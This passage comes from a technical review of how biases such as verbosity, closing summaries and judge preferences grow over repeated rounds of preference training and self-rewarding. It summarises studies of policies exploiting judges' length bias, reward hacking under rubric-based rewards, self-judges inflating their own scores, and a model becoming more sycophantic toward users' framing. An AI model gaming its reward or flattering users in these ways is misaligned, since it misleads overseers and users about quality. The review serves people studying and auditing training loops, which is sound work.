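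Some evidence from image classification suggests that bias grows more slowly when humans supply more of the labels. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) describes a classifier that labelled part of its own training data for 90 rounds. Its bias towards the label "dog" grew faster when it labelled 80% of the samples than when it labelled 50%. Accuracy improved in both cases, by 1.6% and 2.4%, because the dataset grew from 50,000 images to 500,000, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the growing bias.

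### Theory of retraining on selected outputs

The moving-reference result also applies to models that learn only from answers people have picked. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied a loop in which a model produces K candidates, a user picks one with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. Something similar happens when users of an image generator choose one of four pictures and the chosen pictures end up in a training set.

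When K is very large, each round multiplies the previous model's distribution by e^r, just as a round of preference fine-tuning with η = 1 does. Ferbach and colleagues conclude that t rounds are equivalent to one round of RLHF with a penalty weight of 1/t. Users' biases compound in this loop even though no one trains a reward model or sets a penalty.

Each round increases the bias less when there are fewer candidates to choose from. In the running example, one round of selection raises the share of summaries from 20% to 23.9% with two candidates, 26.4% with four and 29.2% with very many. The 23.9% is the share of summaries among the winners of the 10,000 pairs. Five rounds with two candidates would raise the share to 45%.

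Ferbach and colleagues also show how the reward changes over time. Writing r* for the highest reward the first model can reach, they prove that

new average of e^r ≥ old average of e^r + ((K − 1)/K) × variance of e^r / e^(r*)

The average reward therefore keeps rising as long as answers differ in reward, and it approaches the maximum as the variance falls to zero. In the limit, the model produces only its highest-reward answers, in the same relative proportions as at the start. If all of those answers have summaries, every answer the model then produces will have one.

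However, the variance can rise before it falls. In the running example, all the variance comes from summaries, and it increases until half of the answers have one. After five rounds it is still higher than at the start. An auditor who waits for diversity to collapse before looking for a bias will probably look too late.

Variance in quality may disappear much sooner. Suppose half of the original answers are good, a good answer gets one extra unit of reward, and summaries are equally common among good and bad answers. At first, summaries account for 14% of the variance in the judge's reward. After five rounds with a moving reference, more than 99% of answers are good, and summaries account for 87% of the remaining variance. Their share rises because the answers now differ little in quality, while the judge's bias stays the same. Real answers can improve in more ways than this two-level example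 allows, so the shift would probably be slower in practice.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images and learned from 2,500 selected ones. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely an image was to show an aeroplane, the model came to produce almost only aeroplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class, the number of images in each class still became more and more unequal, presumably because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. The second result is more worrying for an auditor because nobody had set out to reward any class, so a list of suspected biases might not have included a preference for particular classes.

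Mixing in original data limits the growth. In the confidence experiment, the classes stayed roughly equal when two thirds of the training data were real images, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. In the running example, if half of each round's training data came from the original model and the other half was selected from a very large number of candidates, the share of summaries would level off at about 32%.

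### Judges with other aims, and several models

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) later studied what happens when a fraction of the people selecting the data follow a different reward from the users', for example because a rival company has hired them. If the two rewards are positively correlated across the model's outputs, the users' expected reward still rises. If they are negatively correlated, it may oscillate or fall, and adding real data is not enough to prevent this.

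A judge that gives a bonus for summaries is a milder case. If summaries are unrelated to quality, the judge's reward is still positively correlated with true quality, so quality should keep improving as summaries become more common. Scores on a quality benchmark can therefore rise while the bias grows.

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) analyses a process in which two groups select outputs in turn, first the model's owner and then the public. If the groups share some favourites, the model converges on those and loses everything that only one group likes best. If they share none, the owner decides which outputs survive, and the public can choose only among these. Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the groups' favourites differ, no such process can at once preserve both groups' favourites, give the groups equal influence and make the outcome independent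 of the starting model.

The owner's advantage seems to depend on the assumption that each new model matches the owner's selection exactly. If both selections reweighted the policy as in the formula above, the two rewards would add up, and users who disliked summaries by 0.5 units would cancel the judge's bonus.

Biases may also pass between models. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyzes two models that train on each other's outputs as well as their own. The models settle at a stable point if each round includes enough real data. But increasing the share of human-selected data for one model can make it less aligned with its users, because this changes the other model, whose outputs the first then trains on. The proof assumes loss functions with a single minimum, which large language models don't have, although experiments showed the same effect. A training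 loop can therefore pick up a bias from someone else's judge if its data include another model's answers.

### Iterated learning

These biases all come from a judge, but repeated training can also amplify the policy's own tendencies. Cognitive scientists study this as *iterated learning*, in which each person learns from someone who learned in the same way. OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, traces the experiments back to Frederic Bartlett, who in 1932 asked people to reproduce a story or picture from memory and gave each reproduction to the next person.

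The mathematical version treats each learner as Bayesian. The learner starts with a prior, the plausibility it assigns to each habit before seeing any evidence, and updates it on examples from the previous learner. As Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) recount in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that a chain of such learners converges to the learners' prior. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses this result to find out what a language model assumes before seeing any examples.

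Whether a bias grows depends on how learners choose between habits. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* notes that learners who pick a habit at random, in proportion to its probability, reproduce the prior, while learners who always adopt the most probable habit may amplify a weak bias. Suppose learners with a first habit end 70% of their answers with a summary, and learners with a second habit end 30% that way. Each new learner's prior gives the first habit a probability of 60%, and the learner sees two answers from the previous learner. In the long run, 60% of learners who choose at random will have the first habit, compared with 85% of those who always adopt the most probable one.

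Ren, Guo and colleagues extend the theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* and add a stage that filters out unsuitable habits. They prove that if each learner in a chain adopts the most probable habit, the chain converges on a habit that the prior favours among those that pass the filter. In preference fine-tuning, the judge acts as the filter. A trait can therefore spread even when the judge is unbiased. For example, if the policy already tends towards summaries, a judge that is indifferent to them won't filter them out.

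In one experiment, a language model repeatedly invented acronyms after seeing examples from the previous generation. Ten of the first 20 examples were common words. When the model continued from its own unfiltered output, common words rose to 96% of the new acronyms. When a filter passed on only rarer ones, the share averaged 50% but varied considerably between runs.

Iterated learning doesn't match preference fine-tuning exactly, because each learner in the chain starts from the same prior, while most fine-tuning loops continue from the previous policy. Ren and colleagues also say that self-rewarding doesn't fit their assumptions directly, because the model passes on evaluations as well as examples.

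Guo and colleagues' experiment suggests that early rounds may be a poor guide to later ones. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on their own text for ten generations, restarting from the original model each time. One measure, how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures, rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. A developer who stopped measuring after the third would have concluded that self-training was improving the model. Keeping a random 70% of the text didn't prevent the decline, but keeping the best 70% did. A separate model selected the best text by testing whether it conveyed its content.

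### Convergence guarantees for self-rewarding

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for a self-rewarding loop whose reference is always the previous round's policy. The proof seems at first to show that such loops correct their own biases, and the paper describes the process as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

The reward in the proof is the model's own log-probability, r(y) = ln π(y), so an answer scores well if the model was already likely to write it, regardless of its quality. Putting this reward into the reweighting formula raises every probability to the power 1 + η before rescaling. If a prompt has only two possible answers and η = 1, an answer's probability rises from 60% to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. An answer that starts at 20% falls to 6% in one round.

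The main theorem limits how often the final model remains unsure of its own favourite answer. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which that answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of the order of

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here n is the number of training examples per round, c is the lowest probability the model gives its favourite answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up. κ₀ is the average of 1 divided by the probability the first model gives its favourite answer, and it measures how unsure that model is. The second term in the brackets shrinks with every round, by a factor of about 5.7 when n = 10,000 and c = 0.1.

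The theorem thus shows only that initial uncertainty stops mattering. Initial preferences still matter, because an exact update raises all probabilities to the same power, which leaves their order unchanged. The answer that dominates at the end is therefore the one that the first model already favoured. If that answer has an unnecessary summary, the loop makes the model more confident in it.

The theorem's assumptions don't include a systematic judge error. They require that the model class contain the optimal policy, that the model's confidence never fall below c and that its top-ranked response stay ahead by γ. The theorem has no outside judge or measure of true quality against which the reward could be wrong. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference". The guarantee also doesn't directly cover their best-known example, the loop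 by Yuan and colleagues, because the reward there is a score that the model gives, not a log-probability.

Experiments confirm that rewarding confidence can be harmful. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found that when models supplied their own rewards, most reward errors were rewards for wrong answers, and these did more damage than failures to reward right ones. Training was robust only if the rewards did not closely follow the policy's confidence, especially when the policy was wrong.

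## Response length over successive rounds in real training runs

Few published training runs track a trait from round to round, and the trait is usually length. The main runs date from 2024 and used models that are now obsolete, but they are still the most direct check on the predicted growth. Later work mostly adds evidence about the causes of that growth. Length is harder to interpret than a redundant summary, because a longer answer may also be a better one.

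### A model that judged itself

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of scoring. They then ran two rounds of DPO on answers the model had scored itself. They call the fine-tuned model iteration 1, so their three iterations include only two rounds of preference training.

| Iteration | Mean length (characters) | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Judge's agreement with human rankings |
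|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,092 | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| 2 | 1,552 | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| 3 | 2,552 | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The second round lengthened responses more than the first but raised the win rate less. Length grew by 42% in the first round and 64% in the second, while the win rate rose by 0.50 and then 0.35 log-odds units. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds.

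The scoring prompt reserved its fifth point for answers "without extraneous information", but responses still grew longer. Several of the other points rewarded coverage. The judge's agreement with people rose throughout, so that measure did not indicate a problem.

The win rates come from GPT-4's judgments, and GPT-4 may favour long answers too. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may account for part of the improvement. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves without knowing which model had written them, and the later models did better, though they could still see how long each answer was.

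### What a length-controlled win rate measures

The win rates in the table come from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that length could easily change the result. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

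Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of winning = model term + φ × tanh(d/s) + instruction term

Here d is the difference in length between the two answers and s is the standard deviation of that difference. Because tanh flattens out, a very large difference counts for little more than a large one. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The coefficient φ plays the same role as the bonus b for summaries in the rater model. Setting the length term to zero gives the *length-controlled win rate*, an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

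After this correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%, a swing nearly four fifths smaller in log-odds. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

The correction can itself be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the defeats to shortness, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Restricting the size of φ reduced this to 12.2%.

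### Three rounds with a fixed judge

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, ran three rounds of training on a 7-billion-parameter model. A fixed reward model judged the answers, and the reference model changed each round. One version added a length penalty from the second round onwards. The table also gives scores on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, and MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10.

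| Model | Mean length | Win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,376 | 12.4% | 17.7% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| One round | about 2,060 | 30.4% | 29.6% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| Three rounds, no penalty | about 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Three rounds, with penalty | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

Without the penalty, answers grew to almost three times the length of GPT-4's, and Liu and colleagues describe meaningless repetition in them. The raw win rate exceeded the length-controlled one by 12 points. (The paper's text gives the length-controlled rate itself as 12%, but its results table has 45.5%.)

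The unpenalised model still improved on the length-controlled measure, from 29.6% to 45.5%. Quality and length therefore seem to have grown together, as the theory predicts when a judge rewards both. On the other two benchmarks, however, the model did worse after three unpenalised rounds than after one.

With the penalty, the length stayed close to 2,000 characters while the length-controlled win rate rose from 29% to 42% and then 50%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on longer answers. Even with the penalty, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third.

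### Did length grow in a straight line?

A summary is either present or absent, but length varies continuously, so the prediction of equal steps in log-odds needs translating. Suppose the judge adds a bonus of c for each unit of ln(length), and the policy's answers to a prompt have normally distributed ln(length) with standard deviation s. An ideal round then gives

new mean of ln(length) = old mean + η × c × s²

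With a moving reference and constant η, c and s, ln(length) rises by the same amount each round, so length grows by a constant percentage per round.

Response length grew faster than that in both experiments. In Yuan and colleagues' run, ln(length) rose by 0.35 and then 0.50. In Liu and colleagues' unpenalised run, it rose by 0.40 in the first round and by an average of about 0.50 per round over the next two.

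Faster growth in response length doesn't show that the judges' bias was growing. Yuan and colleagues used 75% more pairs in their second round. If the push toward longer responses were proportional to the number of pairs, ln(length) would have risen by 0.61, more than it did. Liu and colleagues' judge never changed, so the faster growth in their results must have another cause. Two or three rounds are also too few to tell a straight line from a gentle curve.

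The formula suggests that a weak preference could cause growth of this size. Yuan and colleagues gave the penalty for leaving the reference model a weight of 0.1, which means η = 10. If s is 0.3, a c of only about 0.39 is enough for a rise of 0.35. Given two equally good answers, one twice as long as the other, a judge with that bonus would choose the longer one 57% of the time. Real rounds usually fall short of the ideal, so the actual preference may have been stronger.

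### Why the policy's own answers may speed up growth

Liu and colleagues' first round used answers that other models had written, and later rounds used the policy's own. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this difference directly by training Mistral 7B for one round on 60,000 pairs, with a small reward model called PairRM as the judge. The trained policy's responses averaged 1,623 characters when other models had written the training answers and 2,198 when the policy had written them. The raw win rate was 8.8 points higher with the policy's own answers, but the length-controlled rate was only 2.9 points higher, so length accounted for much of the apparent advantage.

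Shen and colleagues suggest that the policy's own answers are too similar to one another. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, winning and losing answers scored 0.86 when the policy wrote both and 0.64 when other models did. They argue that forcing the policy to separate near-identical answers may produce updates that are too large. Judge bias is another possible explanation, because a slight preference for length decides more verdicts when answers are nearly tied on quality. The experiment can't separate these explanations because both predict longer answers.

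Shen and colleagues also found that responses grew even longer over repeated rounds, which they link to the larger number of training steps. The problem was generally smaller for stronger starting models.

### A third-round fall with another possible cause

A length-controlled win rate can fall for reasons other than length bias. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed DICE, a method that needs no separate judge. It chooses the next round's pairs using a DPO-trained model's implicit reward minus a length penalty.

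For comparison, Chen and colleagues also prompted the model to judge its own answers, much as Yuan and colleagues did. The table shows length-controlled win rates for Llama 3 8B, with raw rates in brackets.

| Round | Prompted judge | DICE |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 18.2% (15.5%) | 18.2% (15.5%) |
| 1 | 20.3% (21.3%) | 25.1% (25.8%) |
| 2 | 21.8% (22.4%) | 27.6% (31.0%) |
| 3 | 16.9% (19.8%) | 20.6% (26.2%) |

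Both methods fell back in the third round. Chen and colleagues suspect this was partly because they used the same prompts in every round, though they didn't test this. They also note that gains from other self-training methods had been reported only up to a similar point.

Length bias is a weaker explanation here. DICE already corrected for length, and Chen and colleagues found that the prompted judge's pairs needed no correction. The raw win rate also fell, even though longer answers tend to raise it. For the prompted judge, it fell less than the length-controlled rate, so longer answers may have played some part.

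### Is a preference for length a bias?

A judge that prefers longer answers may be rewarding what they contain rather than their length. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) separated the amount of information in an answer from its length in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. With GPT-4 as the judge, a GPT-4 answer pasted three times in a row lost to the single copy more often than it won. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also lost, while those that covered more of the relevant points won.

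So GPT-4 was not judging by length alone. But these forms of padding were crude, and a judge can miss subtler ones, as three of the five judges in Soumik's experiment did. A policy in training will learn whatever kind of padding its judge fails to detect.

People also like detail. In Hu and colleagues' human study, people preferred GPT-4's detailed answers to its ordinary ones 61.6% of the time, but preferred its concise answers to the ordinary ones only 10.8% of the time.

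| Type of answer | People | GPT-4, raw | GPT-4, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw rates are closer to people's choices, which suggests that length control removes some real quality along with the bias. This is compatible with the length-controlled rates matching Chatbot Arena better, since the Arena comparison ranks different models, while Hu and colleagues varied how much detail one model gave. An auditor can tell from a gap between the raw and length-controlled rates that length is affecting the verdicts, but not how much of that effect is undeserved.

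Another way to check is to compare answers of similar length. Hu and colleagues did this for three sizes of an open model before and after DPO, which had lengthened the answers by about 40%. Between 68% and 84% of the gain in win rate remained, so longer answers had exaggerated the improvement but did not account for most of it.

Chen and colleagues ran one round of training on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and varied only the length penalty used when choosing preference pairs. With no penalty, the answers averaged 2,570 characters and had a raw win rate of 15.4%. A penalty that made winners and losers about equally long on average reduced the length to 2,109 characters and raised the win rate to 19.3%, so the extra 461 characters had evidently not helped. Doubling the penalty cut the length to 876 characters and the win rate to 9.1%, probably because the answers had lost useful content.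 A preference for length can therefore be reasonable up to a point and a bias beyond it, and a single length bonus measured on short answers may not apply to long ones.

Each claim added to an answer could also be wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training in which the judge checks answers against a list of criteria. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers met more of the criteria that reward including something, but length was almost unrelated to whether answers met the criteria that reward leaving something out. These are correlations, but they suggest that a list mostly of things to include will favour length even if every item on it is sensible.

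### Does DPO itself favour length?

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO can lengthen answers even without a biased judge. DPO compares changes in log-probability summed over every token (a word or part of one) in each answer. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of each token by 0.02 in the winner and 0.01 in the loser. If the winner has 300 tokens and the loser 100, the totals are 6 and 1, so the winner's is higher by 5. If the lengths are reversed, the totals are 2 and 3, so the winner's is lower by 1.

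Lu and colleagues conclude that long winning answers have too much influence on training. This doesn't follow from the formula alone, because DPO makes smaller updates on pairs where the winner already has a large lead. In an ideal round, summing over tokens causes no distortion, since an answer's probability depends on all its tokens. Any distortion must come from ways that real training falls short of the ideal.

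Chen and colleagues' results give this argument some support. In the dataset used to train Zephyr with DPO, preferred and rejected answers had about the same average length. Yet in sets of 16 new answers, the one with the highest implied reward under the trained model was on average 1,031 characters longer than the one with the lowest. The loss is not the only possible source of this gap, because choosing the extremes of 16 exaggerates any preference, and the original labels may still have favoured length among equally good answers.

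Experiments that change the loss but keep the labels also find an effect on length. Lu and colleagues compared the same number of tokens from each answer, which made three models less verbose. Shen and colleagues compared three iterative methods that started from the same Mistral model and used the same prompts and judge. Answers averaged 2,736 characters with DPO, 2,423 with Shen and colleagues' own loss, and 2,163 with the method from *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024). The shared judge can't explain these differences, though other training settings may have contributed.

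However, a loss that shortens answers may be compensating for a biased judge. Shen and colleagues' loss partly acts as a length penalty, because it tends to give more weight to pairs with a shorter winner. They also tested SimPO, which averages the tokens' log-probabilities instead of summing them. Over repeated rounds, SimPO produced much longer answers than the other methods, so summing cannot be the only cause of longer answers.

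Later work shows that length can also grow without DPO. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), DPO lengthened a Russian-language model's answers from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens. Switching to GRPO with only a reward model's score made the problem worse, and the model began generating extra questions and answering them. Reinforcement learning can also shorten answers, depending on the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers shrank almost to nothing under ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only the outcome, but grew without limit under a richer reward that had no length penalty.

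An auditor can test whether the training loss itself makes answers longer by training for one round on pairs in which the winner and loser are similar in quality and equal in length. If the policy's answers still become longer, the judge's preference for length is probably not the only cause.

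## Choosing who judges each round and where the model restarts

Answers grew longer in those training runs both when a fixed reward model judged them and when the policy judged its own answers, so neither choice of judge is enough to stop a bias from growing. Before each round, developers decide who will judge the new answers and which model to start training from. Researchers have tested both decisions, mostly on small models.

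### Refitting the reward model

Developers often refit the reward model each round so that it stays accurate on the policy's newest answers. Wolf and colleagues tested this with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold judge labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the labels and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most designs with eight random seeds and one with four.

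In the first round, the policy's gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. When the policy restarted from the original model each round, later rounds avoided this collapse, and the reward model's scores came closer to the gold judge's. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four in every design. Wolf and colleagues also found that average scores don't show part of the remaining error. When they compared the full distributions of the two sets of scores, the mismatch grew again in every round as the policy moved far from its starting point.

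By the fourth round there are four sets of labels, and developers can train the reward model on the newest set, on a sample from all four, or on everything. Training on everything worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Sampling from all four sets, with the total amount of data held constant, was only slightly better than using the newest set. The amount of data therefore seems to matter more than its variety, which fits earlier findings that reward models trained on more data are harder to overoptimise. However, training on everything makes the reward model take longer to train each round. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this kind of pooling in its description of the basic online procedure.

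Developers can instead keep the reward models from earlier rounds and combine them. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights into a single model. Combining the 70-million-parameter reward models was little better than using the newest one alone. With the larger models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest did nearly as well by round four as pooling the data. Both of these methods require running every reward model on every answer during training, whereas averaging the weights leaves only one model to run.

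### Why fresh labels don't remove a shared bias

The gold judge's labels are correct by definition, so Wolf and colleagues' experiment shows that a small reward model's errors shrink, but not that a bias in the labels would.

If the labellers favour closing summaries as much as the judge in the running example does, pooling four rounds of labels would halve the standard error of the estimated bonus, to about 0.02. The reward model would then learn the bias more precisely.

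Pooling can also preserve a bias after the labellers have dropped it. Suppose the developers notice the problem after round two and write new instructions that stop the labellers favouring summaries. A reward model trained only on round four's labels would learn no bonus, but one trained on all four rounds, with equal numbers of mixed pairs from each, would still learn a bonus of about 0.25. Developers who pool their data should therefore relabel or discard old comparisons when they correct the labellers' bias.

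A reward model can learn a bias that its labellers don't have. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studies a policy whose answers are systematically better when they contain the word "AI". Labellers who judge only quality will then tend to choose answers with the word, and a reward model may learn to reward the word itself. To test for this, the researchers generated matched pairs of answers to 1,000 new prompts, with and without the word. The reward model gave answers with the word an average score of 5.84 and the others 5.23, and it scored the answer with the word higher in 76.9% of pairs. Three reward models designed to be more robust had the same bias. The most biased of the three, which averages the weights of several models, scored the answer with the word higher in 96.8% of pairs. Merging reward models therefore doesn't protect against a bias when all of them have learned from labels with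 the same pattern.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining may also entrench a reward model's errors. The policy's answers determine what the next reward model learns, but ordinary training algorithms treat the reward model as fixed. They push the policy towards answers the current reward model overrates, and those answers then dominate the data for the next one. In a simulation with a very small neural network as the reward model, the policy first approached the best possible output and then drifted away from it, even though the feedback was accurate. The drift was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality, and a larger one could improve the result substantially. Wolf and colleagues' larger reward models also did better than their smaller ones.

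Gauthier and colleagues propose adjusting each answer's reward for the effect that training on the answer would have on the next reward model. An overrated answer then gains less, because accurate feedback on it would lower its score. They tested this on a one-billion-parameter policy, using 817 questions. Excluding ties, the adjusted policy beat the ordinary one in 63% of comparisons when the adjustment used the true preferences. Developers would have to estimate those preferences from two successive reward models, and with that estimate the adjusted policy won only 55%. The theory assumes that the reward model has a single best fit to any dataset, which isn't generally true of large neural networks.

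### Restarting from the original model or the last one

Wolf and colleagues also compared three starting points for each round: the original model, the last policy, and a model with weights between those of the last round's starting model and the last policy. Restarting from the original was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the last round overoptimised again in round two and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in rounds three and four. The researchers attribute this to the policy's answers becoming too uniform after so much training. With labels sampled the same way, policies that restarted from the original improved every round.

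Starting from the intermediate model gave steady improvement on average, particularly with the larger reward models, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover. Wolf and colleagues think this approach might eventually match or overtake restarting from the original model, because a policy that restarts can't build on its earlier training.

Under the theory of moving and fixed references, the starting point shouldn't matter if every round reaches its exact optimum and the penalty is always measured from the original model. Neither condition held here. The penalty was measured from whichever model the round started from, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the starting point from that of the reference. The penalty was also very weak, with a weight of 0.0001, so a policy at a KL divergence of 200 lost only 0.02 units of reward. The number of training steps was therefore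 what limited how far the policy could move in each round, and a policy that continued from the previous round had another 6,000 steps to move further.

Roe and colleagues give more direct evidence about traits. They first trained a model to show a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone. In each later round of DPO, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. When training continued from the latest model, the trait grew across a wide range of settings and became extreme in some runs. With restarts, the trait grew only when they combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and it stopped growing after the second round.

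Without restarts, the growth was easy to miss because a language model usually still rated the answers as highly coherent. But the answers changed in other ways, and in one case the average sentence was much shorter by the fourth round. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how many rounds of DPO build on one another. However, they used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, and no judge compared the answers on their merits. A real judge would sometimes prefer an answer without the trait, which might slow the growth.

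The main argument for continuing from the last model is that training is more stable and the model keeps what it has learned. *sDPO* (2024) divides a preference dataset into parts and trains on them in turn, using the latest model as the reference at each step. The paper also considered starting every step from the original model, but the initial training loss was then much higher, and the final model would have learned from less of the data. Both problems can be solved. The loss was high because the reference had moved while the starting model had not, so resetting the reference as well should fix it. Pooling the data from all rounds lets the restarted model learn from all of it.

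In the running example, restarting the model with the reference reset would stop summaries from spreading after the first ideal round, but refitting the reward model on the same labellers' choices would not.

### A policy that also trains its own judging

Developers can avoid paying for labels by having the policy judge itself. The self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues trains the policy on its answers but not on its verdicts. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training on the verdicts. Llama 3 8B writes seven answers to each prompt and scores each answer 11 times. It then acts as a "meta-judge", comparing two of its verdicts on the same answer and choosing the better one. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers and, in the first two of four rounds, on pairs of verdicts. Each round starts from the model the previous round produced.

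The table compares this loop with one that trains only on answers. Agreement is measured against human rankings of 580 answers to 190 prompts, and the win rates are length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates.

| Round | Agreement, verdicts trained | Agreement, answers only | Win rate, verdicts trained | Win rate, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 63.2% | 63.2% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 57.7% | 63.0% | 27.9% | 26.9% |
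| 2 | 66.6% | 64.1% | 32.7% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 63.4% | 60.2% | 35.5% | 34.9% |
| 4 | 63.0% | 61.5% | 39.4% | 35.5% |

The model's answers improved every round, but its agreement with people peaked in round two and ended about where it had started. Some of this movement may be chance, because there were so few prompts. The paper suggests agreement fell because the policy's answers had become less like the human ones in the test. Agreement with GPT-4, measured on a different set of answers, rose from 51.5% before training to 57.4% after round four. A developer who checked the judge only against GPT-4 would have missed the decline after round two.

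The meta-judge developed biases too. When two verdicts gave different scores, it chose the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. If we treat this preference as a bonus for high scores, the bonus grew from 0.5 to 3.7 log-odds units in one round. The earlier calculation for a self-rewarding loop assumed growth of 20% a round, which now looks low, although some of the higher scores may have been correct. The meta-judge also came to favour whichever verdict it saw first, despite a correction for order.

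As a result, the judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds of training on verdicts. Most scores are now close to the maximum, which leaves little room to distinguish a good answer from a better one. The paper lists the score bias and the order bias among the method's main limitations.

The developers did control one bias they had expected, a bias toward longer answers. When several answers had similar scores, they used the shortest high-scoring answer as the winner and the longest low-scoring one as the loser. Answers stayed close to 2,000 characters throughout, and without this rule in the fourth round, the average would have been 2,212 instead of 2,003. Self-judging can therefore work reasonably well when developers have identified a bias in advance, but training the judge can create others.

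### Becoming decisive without becoming more accurate

A more recent experiment shows how a self-judging policy can improve on one measure and get worse on another. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemma 4 with about 4 billion effective parameters to argue about moral dilemmas. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic solver to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt and judged every pair on argument quality. The judge changed at every training step because the policy was also the judge.

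The researchers then tested the model on moral questions from other sources.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options are reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Reply accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever side tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

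The trained model gave firmer and more consistent verdicts, but it was also more easily swayed by how users described a problem. Its sycophancy hardly changed, and it understood fables slightly less well. Its arguments had shifted towards words such as "must" and "should", which the judge rewarded more than any other stylistic feature the researchers measured.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict may accept the premises in the prompt because that is the easiest way to reach one. A second result fits this explanation. Showing the untrained model four examples of firm answers made it even more consistent than training did, and it accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases.

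As precautions, the researchers had the model judge every pair in both orders and counted a changed verdict as a tie. The penalty for moving away from the reference model always used the original model as the reference. Judgments from a separate 31-billion-parameter model, which they never trained, confirmed that advice had become more direct and that the policy accepted users' framing more often. They also repeated the experiment twice, once with invented dilemmas and once with training applied to the model's private reasoning as well as its answers. In both variants, the model became more consistent but no less sycophantic.

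Their length penalty compared each argument with the other seven for the same prompt. This removed the judge's preference for longer arguments, but average length still grew from 780 to 1,078 words because a comparison within the group can't detect growth that all eight arguments share. An auditor should therefore also compare the length of new answers with the length of the original model's answers.

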